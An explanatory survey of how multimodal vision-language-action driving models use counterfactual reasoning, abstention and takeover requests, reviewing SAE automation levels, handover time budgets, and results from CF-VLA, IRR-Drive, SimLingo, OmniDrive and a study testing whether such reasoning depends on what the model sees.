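# Counterfactual Reasoning, Abstention and Handover to the Driver in Multimodal Driving Models

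## What happens when a driving model asks a human to take over?

A takeover request is an automated car's signal for the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* lists familiar triggers, including motorway exits, failed sensors, road works and extreme weather. Some driving models that take in camera images and produce both language and a driving plan can also examine what a plan would lead to before the car carries it out. This is a form of counterfactual reasoning, which means reasoning about what would follow from an action not taken, or what would have followed had the past been different. When no plan has good enough grounds, the model can abstain, meaning it declines to act on its own, and this can also trigger a takeover request.

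A handover request helps only if the model detects early that it lacks grounds for a decision, and if a person who may have been writing an email is driving competently some seconds later. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately.

### From camera images to a driving plan

Engineers first built automated driving systems as a chain of separate modules. A perception module finds vehicles and lane markings, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Jiang, Huang and colleagues note in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that this design lets engineers build, test and improve each module on its own. The drawback is that errors pass from one module to the next uncorrected. If the perception module reports a parked van but not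 the hidden space behind it, the planning module plans as if the road were clear.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text. Its vision encoder converts the images into numbers, and a language model generates words from them. Given a picture of a street, a VLM can describe a van and add that someone might step out from behind it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a VLM used this way in a driving system comments on the scene without deciding what the car should do, and that its text may describe hazards that do not exist.

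A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a vision-language model (VLM) to output a driving plan or control commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x is everything the model receives at one moment: typically images from six to eight cameras, sometimes laser measurements of distance, a text instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's own speed and steering angle. F is the VLM, which merges these inputs into one representation, and H is the action head, which converts that representation into the action a. The action may be a series of points that the car should reach at set times, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. It may also be words, including short labels known as meta-actions ("decelerate", "left lane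 change").

Action heads differ in how much they show about a model's uncertainty. Some calculate a single path, which gives no indication of how close the next-best path was. Others score a set of candidate paths and select the best, so they already have alternatives to compare. Still others generate paths by a random process that can yield several different futures. Designs also differ in how much they leave to the VLM. In the single-system designs that Hu and colleagues describe, the VLM produces the action directly. In dual-system designs, it provides slower, high-level guidance, and a separate planner works out the motion and can enforce physical and safety limits.

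This architecture does not produce takeover requests by itself, so someone has to add a rule that alerts the driver when the plan is weak. Jiang and colleagues list the outputs as control signals, trajectories and, in some models, explanations, and they treat the person in the car as a source of commands and questions.

### Who watches the road, and who responds at the limit?

The alarm's meaning depends on what the person was supposed to be doing when it sounded. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, three of which are relevant here.

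| Level | Who must watch the road? | Who must respond when the system reaches its limit? | What a takeover request means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, with or without a warning | A prompt to someone who is already supervising |
| 3 | The system | The person in the driver's seat | A call back to a task that the person was free to leave |
| 4 | The system | The system | An invitation; the car can reach a safe stop if nobody accepts |

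At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but it recognizes only some of the events on the road, and the driver must catch the rest. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard that defines the levels, gives General Motors' Super Cruise as an example. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. A Level 2 driver should therefore already be watching the road before any takeover request. A request may help, but the driver cannot assume the road ahead is safe because none has come.

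At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as congested traffic on certain motorways. The person may look away but must remain receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a telephone ring without having watched the telephone. Some mechanical failures, such as a burst tire, should prompt a Level 3 user to take over even without an alert. For hazards on the road ahead, however, the user depends on the system for an alert and may keep looking away until one comes.

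A Level 3 car therefore has to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, in the standard's wording. Wendling said in her SAE International interview that it makes no sense to turn over the driving when both safety and time are critical. The car must manage the emergency and hand over afterwards. So a Level 3 car should request a takeover while the danger is still uncertain, not once a pedestrian is already stepping out from behind the van.

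A Level 4 system must reach a safe state without help. It may still alert the person in the driver's seat, for example shortly before the motorway ends, but SAE International reserves the term "request to intervene" for Level 3. The design has to allow for the person being asleep.

A VLA has no level of its own. Manufacturers assign a level to a driving feature based on what they designed it to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. The roles likewise describe what the design requires of people, not whether they will do it. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still responsible for responding.

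### One handover, from doubt to stable driving

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment by which the driver must have acted. Suppose a car is travelling at a constant 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, and the driver must have acted by the time the car reaches the van. With a budget of 10 seconds, the model must request the takeover about 139 metres before the van. With 3 seconds, it can wait until the van is about 42 metres away. A van two metres wide fills less than one degree of a camera's view from 139 metres, and a little under three degrees from 42. A longer budget therefore gives the driver more time to respond, but the model has to judge from a smaller patch of the image whether the space hidden by the van matters.

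The street setting is a simplification. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping systems only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A system approved only under that regulation could not be active beside this van. The same arithmetic applies on a motorway, with higher speeds and longer distances.

A handover is the whole process of passing control from the car to the driver. It begins when the car detects a measurable sign of doubt, such as a confidence score below a threshold, disagreement between candidate plans, or a predicted collision if it follows the chosen plan. The car then asks the driver to take over, but keeps driving for the moment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of driver studies, describes a sequence in which the car also takes precautions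 such as slowing down. The United Nations regulation, which calls the request a "transition demand", also requires the car to shut off any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving.

*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* divides the driver's preparation into perceiving the warning, processing it, becoming aware of the situation, deciding what to do, and moving hands and feet back to the controls. In the van example, becoming aware of the situation is probably the hard step. The driver looks up and sees a dry street and a parked van, but can't tell from a chime that the warning is about someone who may be standing behind the van. The driver can put a hand on the wheel without understanding any of this.

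The review defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Engineers have to choose a physical sign of that input. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, a proposal for a Level 3 system, uses a steering torque above 2 newton metres or a brake pedal pressed by more than 5%, neither of which shows that the driver has understood the danger.

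Drivers also need time after their first input before they are driving well. In an experiment reported in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers received a takeover instruction and had to steer around an obstacle. The paper divides their driving into a stage with no control, a stage of overshoot, and a stable stage. It illustrates this pattern with three drivers, one novice, one of ordinary experience and one skilled, so it is better evidence of how the process unfolds than of how long it usually takes. The measurements start at the instruction and cover the driver's response, not what would lead a car to issue it.

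The lane-change proposal puts these intervals into a test that a car could run before it relies on a handover. Total takeover time is the sum of three parts: the driver's reaction, the resumption of control, and stabilization. The time available is

time budget = (distance to the hazard − safety distance) / speed,

and the handover is feasible only if the budget is at least as long as the total. With a safety distance of 10 metres, a figure chosen here for illustration, the 139 metres before the van yield 9.3 seconds and the 42 metres yield 2.3. The margin hardly matters to the long budget and takes almost a quarter of the short one. When the budget falls short, the proposed system escalates the warning and at the same time brakes or takes other evasive action. Counting stabilization is a sensible strictness, because a driver who first touches the wheel just before reaching the van has technically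 taken over and may still be in the overshoot stage. The uncertain quantity in the test is the driver's time, which varies from person to person and which the car has to estimate in advance.

If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk maneuver, in which it tries to reach a safer state by itself, usually by slowing and stopping. The United Nations regulation requires this of the systems it covers. Under SAE International's definitions, by contrast, a Level 3 car may be able to pull over when the road has a free shoulder, but it need not be able to do so everywhere. SAE classifies a controlled stop in the lane after an unanswered request as a "failure mitigation strategy", which is outside the automated driving system proper. In either case, the car may end up stopped in traffic.

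### Four responses to doubt and two errors

Besides handing over to the driver, a car can revise its plan, keep its path and slow down, or stop when its model is uncertain. Revising the plan could mean, for instance, passing the van with more room to the side if the opposite lane is free.

The parked van example shows how differently these responses use time. Ignoring any braking delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 19 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared slows it from 50 to 30 km/h in about 31 metres, and the harder braking would then stop it within another 7. The 42 metres that give a distracted driver three seconds or less therefore give the car ample room to slow before it reaches the van. Slowing also lengthens the time budget, so it works well alongside a request to take over. The car could also stop, but a car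 that stopped beside every parked van would be useless, and drivers behind might not expect it.

A handover may also be a poor choice here because the driver cannot see through the van either. Handing over helps when the driver has something the model lacks, such as a better understanding of a police officer's gesture or a strange object on the road. If the missing information is hidden from both, slowing down protects the pedestrian more than changing drivers does. To choose well among the four responses, a system needs some indication of why it is uncertain, which a single confidence score does not provide.

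A system that decides whether to raise an alarm can make two kinds of error. A missed danger occurs when the system acts on an unsafe plan without raising an alarm. For example, the car holds 50 km/h past the van, too fast to stop for a person who steps out, and the driver gets no warning. A needless request is a takeover request in a situation the system would have handled safely. The car would have slowed and passed the van, but the driver has to drop what they were doing and take the wheel. If an alarm sounds whenever a doubt score passes a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more unsafe plans but also disturbs the driver more often, especially on city streets, where parked vans are common.

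The consequences of each error depend on the level of automation. At Level 2, watching the road is still the driver's job, so an attentive driver may catch a danger the model misses. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to be reading, so if the model misses a pedestrian, nobody else may be watching.

Both errors are hard to count. A log without collisions may still contain missed dangers, because a plan can be unsafe even if the pavement behind the van happened to be empty that day. Needless requests are hard to identify because, once the driver has taken over, the log records what the driver did, not whether the system would have coped. That has to be reconstructed, for instance by rerunning the scene in simulation.

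## How does a driving model reason about actions it has not taken?

Suppose a parked van may be hiding a pedestrian. Before the car reaches the van, one can ask what would happen if the car held 50 km/h. After a collision, one can ask whether slowing to 30 km/h would have prevented it. Judea Pearl puts these questions on different levels of a hierarchy in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The bottom level, association, covers statistical patterns. The middle level, intervention, covers the effects of actions and includes the first question. The top level, counterfactuals, covers how past events would have gone if something had been different, and includes the second.

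The answer to an intervention question is P(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y if one carries out action x. The answer to a retrospective question is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that the actual action was x′ and the actual outcome was y′. Knowing what happened changes the answer. Suppose one parked van in a hundred hides a person who is about to step out 10 metres ahead of the car. With hard braking, the car stops in about 19 metres from 50 km/h and 7 metres from 30 km/h, so the chance of a collision is 1% at the higher speed and zero at the lower. After a collision, it is certain that someone stepped out, so the retrospective answer depends only on whether a slower car would have stopped in time.

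Counterfactuals in this sense always start from what happened in a specific situation, as *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) explains. They also need stronger assumptions. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), answering them requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms. For instance, a car doing 30 km/h reaches the van later than one doing 50, so the model needs an assumption about whether the pedestrian would still have stepped out just in front of the car.

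Papers on driving models usually use "counterfactual" for the question of what would happen if the car took a given action, asked before it acts. Pearl's hierarchy classes this as an intervention. To make training data, researchers typically take a recorded drive and change only what the car did. This resembles the retrospective question of what would have happened if the car had acted differently, but it assumes that other road users would have moved in exactly the same way.

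Researchers have made driving models account for untried actions by adding those actions to the training data, having a separate model simulate each plan, and training the driving model to criticize its own plan.

### Training on actions that nobody took

Recordings of human driving mostly show one safe action per scene, so a model trained on them gets few examples of bad plans and their consequences. In *OmniDrive*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated such examples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They sorted the recorded paths into typical maneuvers, such as turning left or accelerating, and simulated these maneuvers in each scene. A rule-based checklist then identified those that would hit an object, leave the road or run a red light. For traffic rules that the dataset's annotations did not cover, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the maneuver from the images. GPT-4 also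 turned the results into questions and answers. In one example, the question is what could happen if the car accelerates and turns left, and the answer is that it could collide with oncoming traffic.

Wang and colleagues tested how well models answered such questions. Omni-L, the better of their two main designs on average, recognized 71% of the maneuvers that would have ended in a collision, but only 34% of its collision warnings were correct. When it called a maneuver safe, it was right 72% of the time. Both figures would be poor for an alarm, but the simulated maneuvers probably include far more bad plans than a working planner would propose, so the percentages do not apply to a car on the road.

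The training data also reduced the share of the model's own plans that would have led to a collision, from 3.22% to 1.90% in an open-loop test, which compares plans with recorded driving. For these results, the researchers had withheld the car's speed and motion from the model. When they supplied that information, the rate dropped to 0.35%, about the same as the 0.37% of Ego-MLP, a simple planner that uses the car's motion and no camera images. Since Ego-MLP does this well without seeing the road, a low collision rate on this test is weak evidence that a model understands the road.

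A model can also describe a scene correctly but plan an action that contradicts its description. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports a red light while its plan accelerates. To address this, the researchers use "action dreaming", which trains the model to connect words with plans. If an instruction only describes what the recorded driver did, the model can guess the plan from the image and ignore the words. They therefore generated several instructions for the same scene in the driving simulator CARLA, such as speeding up, changing lanes or heading for a traffic cone. Their software computes the car's path for each instruction and checks it for collisions with other road users, who keep to their original paths.

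SimLingo learns two ways of handling these instructions. With a "dreamer" setting on, it plans whatever the instruction demands, even a crash, but the plan is never executed. With the setting off, it must reject unsafe instructions. In the first mode, SimLingo followed 73% of instructions in a simulated town excluded from its dreaming data. A baseline trained only on CARLA's standard commands followed 24.5% according to the results table, or 28.2% according to the text. These figures don't measure how reliably SimLingo refuses unsafe instructions. Such a refusal is close to abstention, except that the model rejects someone else's instruction rather than its own plan.

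Renz and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, in which the simulator carries out the model's plans, so they affect what happens next. Adding the dreaming data raised the share of successful routes from 64.9% to 67.3%, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Having the model explain its next action before planning it did not produce a statistically significant improvement. Action dreaming clearly taught SimLingo to turn words into plans, but there is only weak evidence that this improved its driving.

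### Simulating each plan with a separate model

A system can also simulate possible futures while it drives. A planner proposes several paths, a world model predicts how the scene will develop if the car takes each one, and a verifier scores the results and selects a path or rejects them all. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites several robotics systems of this kind.

Some driving models predict the future for purposes other than checking a plan. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists models that use prediction in different ways. Epona generates long driving videos and applies what it has learned to planning, while DriveVLA-W0 predicts future images mainly to give the model more to learn from during training.

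Peng and colleagues object that an external simulator can evaluate a plan but can't help the driving model understand its own reasoning. For a handover, it seems more important that the check catches unsafe plans. A separate verifier may not share the planner's mistakes, and if it scores every candidate badly, that is a clear reason to request a handover. But the verifier is only as good as the predictions it receives. If the world model never predicts people stepping out from behind vans, the verifier won't reject a path because of that risk. Peng and colleagues did not compare their model with a system that uses an external verifier, so their experiments can't show which design works better.

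### Reflection inside the model: Counterfactual VLA

Peng and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, UCLA and Stanford, wanted a VLA to find faults in its own plan without outside help. They released Counterfactual VLA (CF-VLA) in December 2025, and the paper went on to the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. The model receives two seconds of video from a wide-angle and a telephoto camera, both facing forward, along with the car's last 1.6 seconds of motion. It then plans the next 6.4 seconds as follows:

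1. It writes a first plan in meta-actions, each with a start and end time. One group covers speed (such as "accelerate" or "wait"), another covers turning, and another covers lane changes.
2. It generates either the word "Action", which takes it straight to step 4, or the word "Thinking", followed by a short paragraph on what is wrong with the plan.
3. After the paragraph, it writes revised meta-actions.
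4. It generates a trajectory of 64 points, ten for each second, that follows the latest meta-actions.

The supplement to *Counterfactual VLA* gives an example of the loop near a pedestrian crossing. The model first planned to accelerate for 1.8 seconds and then keep that speed. Its reasoning mentioned a pedestrian and a yield sign and recommended braking between 1.8 and 2.3 seconds. The revised plan added half a second of braking, but between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds, so the text influenced the plan without fully determining it.

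CF-VLA contains no simulator, although Peng and colleagues write that this step simulates potential outcomes. The model generates a sentence such as "this could lead to a collision" in the same way as any other sentence, and the sentence is not based on predicted positions or collision probabilities.

#### How the model learns to correct itself

Ordinary driving data contain no examples of a bad plan followed by a correction, so Peng and colleagues created them from the model's own mistakes, using a process they call rollout, filter and label.

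For the rollout, an earlier version of the model, which lacks counterfactual reasoning, plans every training scene twice. The first time, it generates its own meta-actions and six trajectories based on them (x_free). The second time, it receives meta-actions that the researchers' software extracted from the human driver's recorded path, and it generates six more trajectories (x_pf, for "pre-filled"). The error of a trajectory is the average distance between its points and the driver's recorded positions, x*. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) of each set is the smallest of its six errors.

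The filter keeps a scene only if it meets two conditions:

minADE(x_pf, x*) < minADE(x_free, x*) and minADE(x_free, x*) > 0.5.

The first condition means that the human driver's meta-actions lead to a better trajectory, so the model's verbal plan was at least partly at fault. The second removes scenes that the model already handles well. For example, a scene passes if the error falls from 1.4 to 0.6 with the driver's meta-actions. It fails if the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, because the model was already close, or if it rises from 1.4 to 1.6, because the driver's meta-actions did not help. The inequality sets no minimum improvement, so a drop from 1.4 to 1.39 would also pass.

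A much larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, writes the reasoning for the remaining scenes. It receives the video, the flawed meta-actions and the human driver's meta-actions, and must explain in at most 80 words why the flawed ones are worse. Its prompt requires visible evidence for each correction and forbids any hint that it has seen the answer. The larger model therefore justifies a correction it was given, while CF-VLA has to find the correction itself. Tests of other driving models also give reason to doubt that fluent reasoning depends on the image.

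This process also defines a good plan as what the human driver did. If a driver passed the van at 50 km/h and nobody stepped out, "keep speed" counts as the right answer, so corrections can make a plan less cautious. In one example from the supplement, the reasoning shortens a planned deceleration from 4.5 seconds to 0.3 seconds because the road ahead looks clear.

The full training data come from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and about 200,000 samples contain counterfactual reasoning. Peng and colleagues excluded the flawed first plans from the training objective so that the model would not learn to repeat them. Because many training scenes contained no reasoning, CF-VLA also learned to skip the "Thinking" step in some scenes and answer directly. This is called adaptive reasoning, since the model spends extra computation only on some scenes. Whether it reasons depends on the next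 word it generates, not on a separate measure of difficulty. In the main test it reasoned in 15% of scenes, more often during turns, during lane changes and near pedestrians or cyclists. After the researchers put the trained model through the same process again, it reasoned in 8%.

#### Results against each baseline

The table compares models that did not receive the planned route. The trajectory-only model generates a path directly, and the meta-action model writes a verbal plan first but never revises it.

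| Model | Minimum error (minADE) | Average error | Plans with a collision | Plans that leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.928 | 1.828 | 2.44% | 7.20% |
| Meta-action | 0.841 | 1.622 | 2.24% | 6.25% |
| CF-VLA, first round | 0.765 | 1.561 | 1.91% | 6.01% |
| CF-VLA, second round | 0.765 | 1.503 | 1.94% | 5.83% |

CF-VLA's minimum error is 17.6% lower than the trajectory-only model's and 9% lower than the meta-action model's. Peng and colleagues also report that the second-round CF-VLA model has 20.5% fewer collisions than the trajectory-only model, or about 19 per thousand planned trajectories instead of 24. The first-round model has 14.7% fewer than the meta-action model. A collision here is an overlap within five seconds between the planned path and another road user's recorded path, so the measure does not account for how that person might have reacted.

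Route information helped more than reflection did. When the meta-action model received 20 points marking the road to follow over the next 80 metres, its minimum error fell from 0.841 to 0.726. Some of the original error must therefore have arisen because the model lacked information about where the driver wanted to go, which has little to do with danger. Adding reflection then lowered the error further, to 0.671, and reduced collisions from 1.96% to 1.77%.

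### How much of the gain comes from the reasoning?

Peng and colleagues also tested the first-round model without letting it choose when to reason. Its minimum error rose only from 0.765 to 0.790 when it never reasoned, but to 0.932, slightly worse than the trajectory-only model, when it had to reason in every scene. Its revised meta-actions also matched the human driver's less well than its first ones had. This is probably because CF-VLA's training examples of reasoning came mostly from scenes where the first plan was wrong, so forcing it to reason acts as a signal that the plan has a fault, and it changes plans that were fine. A system therefore could not prompt this model to check whether a plan is safe and treat any criticism as grounds for a takeover request.

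Another experiment separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the choice of training scenes. The researchers retrained the meta-action model on the scenes that had passed the filter, but without the reasoning. Its minimum error fell from 0.841 to 0.791, about two thirds of the improvement that first-round CF-VLA achieved. The retrained model (1.504) and CF-VLA with reasoning switched off (1.489) both had a lower average error than first-round CF-VLA (1.561). CF-VLA needed a second round to match the retrained model, at 1.503.

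The better measure depends on how the car uses the plans. The minimum error is low if one of the six trajectories is good, even if the other five are poor. But the car can follow only one, and which is closest to what a human would do isn't known in advance. If the car picks one at random, the average error is the better guide, and on that measure the case for reasoning is weak. The minimum error becomes relevant if something else can reliably choose the best trajectory. The comparison does not include collision rates for the retrained model, so it is unknown how much of the safety gain comes from reasoning.

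The supplement also shows cases where reflection made a sound plan worse. On a straight city road, CF-VLA first planned to stay in its lane, as the human driver did. It then reasoned that the left lane looked less congested and revised its plan to change lanes. Its cameras all faced forward, so it could not have detected a car approaching from behind in that lane. In another scene, it first planned to wait about three seconds for a vehicle to clear the way and then drive on. Its reasoning then attributed the wait to a red light instead, and the revised plan kept the car stopped for the full 6.4 seconds, although the human driver moved off after 4.5.

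All these results are open-loop, so the tests did not show how CF-VLA's revisions would affect what happened next. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the same scenes because NVIDIA's data are proprietary. The 6.4-second planning horizon is also short for a handover. At 50 km/h, the car travels 89 metres in that time, but giving the driver ten seconds requires a request 139 metres before the van. At that point, a model that examines only its current plan would be checking a stretch of road that ends 50 metres before the van.

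CF-VLA also has no way to abstain. Its instructions allow it to keep the first plan or correct it, and it outputs a trajectory in both cases. Even the meta-action "wait" is a driving decision that the car carries out by itself. The model does not check its revised plan, so it cannot signal that the correction failed to remove the danger.

### Reflecting on a predicted map

Text describes distances and positions only roughly, so IRR-Drive, the model that Chen and colleagues present in *Intend, Reflect, Refine*, also predicts a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above. The model first writes down its intention, then predicts how the map would look if the car followed it. It describes the risks in this map, revises the intention and generates a trajectory for the next four seconds. IRR-Drive takes the prediction step from world models but runs it inside the driving model.

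The training examples also differ from CF-VLA's. Chen and colleagues scored an early planner's trajectories in simulation and marked the 4,000 worst-scoring scenes as challenging. For each of these scenes, the simulator drew the map that would result from the flawed trajectory, and a VLM wrote a critique based on the map and the score. The critique thus starts from a simulated consequence, such as a collision or too small a gap, but the corrected intention still comes from the human driver.

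The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. Much of the reward came from a driving score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, EP for progress along the route and C for comfort. The formula multiplies by NC and DAC, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. A separate reward discouraged reflection in simple scenes. In challenging scenes, the model could skip reflection only if its plan already scored well enough. Without this reward, the model reflected in only 1.9% of scenes, compared with 20.6% for the final version.

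On NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from real recordings, IRR-Drive scored 91.3 out of 100, level with the best earlier model in the comparison. It used both text and a map in its reasoning. Versions with only one of the two scored 90.5 or 90.6, and those with neither scored 89.9. On the second version of the benchmark, IRR-Drive scored 89.0, against 87.1 for the next best model. Chen and colleagues call these closed-loop results, but the test falls between open-loop and closed-loop because NAVSIM simulates the car's motion without other road users reacting to it. The evidence for IRR-Drive is more reproducible than that for CF-VLA, but CF-VLA does not appear in the comparison, and without a shared test nobody can say which form of reflection works better.

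Reflecting in every scene did less harm here than in CF-VLA, probably because Chen and colleagues trained a separate version to reflect every time. That version scored 0.2 points more than one that never reflected, but it took an average of 3.03 seconds per scene instead of 1.46. The adaptive version scored highest and took an average of 1.70 seconds.

The version that always reflected scored better than the adaptive one on time to collision (95.2 against 93.7) but worse on progress (86.2 against 88.5), a trade-off that the overall score does not show. Reinforcement learning as a whole had a similar effect, raising the progress score from 81.1 to 88.5 while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell slightly, from 98.6 to 98.0. A designer who cared most about missed dangers might reasonably choose the slower, always-reflecting version over the one with the best overall score.

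Reflection takes 3.03 seconds, which uses up all of a three-second time budget before the driver hears anything. Chen and colleagues measured this time on an H800, a data-center processor, and acknowledge that the model is not yet fully suitable for real-time use.

Like CF-VLA, IRR-Drive always outputs a trajectory. Engineers could base an abstention rule on its predicted map, so that the car asks the driver to take over if the map for the revised plan still shows a collision. Chen and colleagues did not build or test such a rule. In the parked van example, it would work only if the model put a possible pedestrian on the map where its cameras cannot see.

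## Does the reasoning follow from what the model sees?

A model approaching a parked van may write that a pedestrian could step out from behind it. That warning is a good reason to hand over to the driver if the model wrote it because of the van. But a model can also write it because warnings about pedestrians are common in its training text, and the wording is the same in both cases. Researchers test for this by changing the video, the reasoning or the instructions and checking what else changes.

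Oh and Lee (2026) tested counterfactual reasoning most directly, in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They concluded that counterfactual reasoning makes driving models more cautious but no better at finding the cause of a danger.

### Matched models with and without the reasoning

Oh and Lee used 8,005 videos filmed from cars, some of accidents and some of normal driving, and set aside 1,344 of them for testing. Each video has one correct meta-action: Stop, Decelerate or Keep (hold the current speed). They fine-tuned two versions of each of five open VLMs with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Both versions report whether an accident happens, whether the car with the camera is involved and what caused the accident, and then choose a meta-action.

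Only one version writes a counterfactual question and answer before choosing. For an accident, the question might be what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal. For an uneventful video, the model makes up a mishap, such as a car suddenly stopping. The accident question is retrospective, on the top level of Pearl's hierarchy, whereas models such as CF-VLA reason about actions they have yet to take.

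The table shows how often each model chose the correct meta-action, first without the counterfactual step and then with it. The last column averages the three classes, weighted by their size in the test set.

| Model | Stop | Decelerate | Keep | All test videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4% → 26.2% | 29.2% → 24.9% | 78.0% → 67.2% | 51% → 46% |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3% → 26.5% | 22.8% → 26.2% | 83.2% → 78.8% | 52% → 53% |
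| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1% → 27.8% | 25.4% → 27.4% | 74.3% → 73.8% | 49% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7% → 45.7% | 38.2% → 36.7% | 59.3% → 45.1% | 45% → 43% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9% → 30.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 69.7% → 53.8% | 46% → 42% |

With counterfactual reasoning, every model recognized more of the videos that called for stopping and fewer of those that called for keeping speed. The results for Decelerate were mixed. Oh and Lee describe this as a shift toward conservative actions. But the models could barely do the task, with or without counterfactuals. Keep is the correct answer for half the test videos, so a model that always answered Keep would score 50%. None of the ten versions beats that by more than three percentage points, and six fall below it.

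With counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported an accident in 75.6% of the accident videos, up from 60.9%, but also in 67.4% of the videos without an accident, up from 50.6%. The model states whether an accident happens before it writes any counterfactual, so the counterfactual text cannot have influenced that answer. The shift must come from the training or from the longer prompt.

A model that guessed would have a gap of zero between those two rates. After counterfactual training, the gap shrank from 10.3 to 8.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and clearly widened only in InternVL2-2B, from 12.9 to 20.4. For most of the models, then, the training had much the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold, since they caught more dangers but also raised more false alarms.

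Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct decisions, did not remove the shift. After training with the first method, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognized 24 percentage points more of the Stop videos with the reasoning than without it, the same difference as before reinforcement learning. With the second method, the difference was 31 points. The reward included a bonus for stopping when necessary and a penalty for failing to, which itself encourages caution. When Oh and Lee removed the bonus and penalty under the first method, the difference was still 17.7 points.

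On normal driving videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted Stop or Decelerate in 61 to 69% of cases with the reasoning, depending on the training method, and in 12 to 25% without it. A car that used the reasoning and asked the driver to take over at each of these predictions would disturb the driver in about two out of three normal scenes, although it could slow down instead.

Oh and Lee suspected that words about danger might trigger this caution, so they added text about hazards to some normal videos and neutral text to others. In the models with counterfactual training, the neutral text produced more false predictions of Stop or Decelerate (70 to 79%) than the hazard text (60 to 72%), so alarming words alone cannot explain the caution.

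### Hiding the cause of the accident

Oh and Lee masked parts of the video frames from before a collision to test whether decisions depended on the cause of the accident. They covered the object that caused the accident, other objects, or patches of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the mask hid the cause, while the models changed theirs about equally often whatever it hid.

Without counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the mask covered the cause, 45.7% when it covered other objects and 45.8% when it covered background. With the training, the figures were 52.4%, 54.6% and 51.9%. InternVL2-2B with the training was slightly more selective, at 45.1% for the cause, 40.4% for other objects and 41.6% for background, but the difference was similar without it.

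Oh and Lee do not report how often the decisions changed when nothing was masked, and the models' answers vary a great deal between attempts. In 16 attempts at each video, the Qwen model without counterfactuals found the correct action at least once for 95% of the Decelerate videos, though a single attempt succeeded for only 38%. If the masking experiment sampled answers in the same random way, much of the 46% could be ordinary variation. The models would still have failed to single out the cause, but the reason might be that their answers are unstable rather than that they don't use the image.

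*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a better control, used on general VLMs. An image editor removes an object from one copy of a picture and redraws another copy without removing anything. If the answer changes just as often for the redrawn copy, the missing object did not cause the change. The analysis also separates objects relevant to the question from irrelevant ones.

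Oh and Lee also estimated which parts of the image influenced each word the model generated, and measured how much those parts overlapped with the object that caused the accident. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B what the car should do, the overlap was 17.4% without counterfactual training and 17.5% with it. Some other comparisons showed gains of one or two points, which Oh and Lee do not regard as meaningful. The counterfactual reasoning changed the model's decisions far more than it changed which parts of the image influenced its words.

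### Why driving straight can lower the error

Oh and Lee looked for a similar effect in planned paths, using OmniDrive's data. They found that training on its counterfactual examples reduced the share of paths that moved at least 0.5 metres sideways from 6.58% to 1.93%. In the scenes where the human driver had moved that far, the share fell from 18.85% to 5.55%.

A model can lower its average error by always planning to go straight, because most recorded driving is straight. Suppose the driver moves three metres sideways in 10 out of 100 scenes. A model that always plans to go straight is wrong by three metres in those 10 scenes, so its average error is 0.30 metres. Another model recognizes five of the 10 maneuvers but swerves by three metres in 10 scenes where the driver went straight. It is wrong by three metres in 15 scenes, so its average error is 0.45 metres, even though it is the only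 one of the two that anticipates any maneuvers.

This could explain some of the improvements that earlier papers attributed to counterfactual reasoning. But Oh and Lee's test counts sideways movements rather than errors, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. Moving sideways less is also not always more cautious. A car may need more room to pass the parked van safely, in which case staying in its lane at 50 km/h is riskier.

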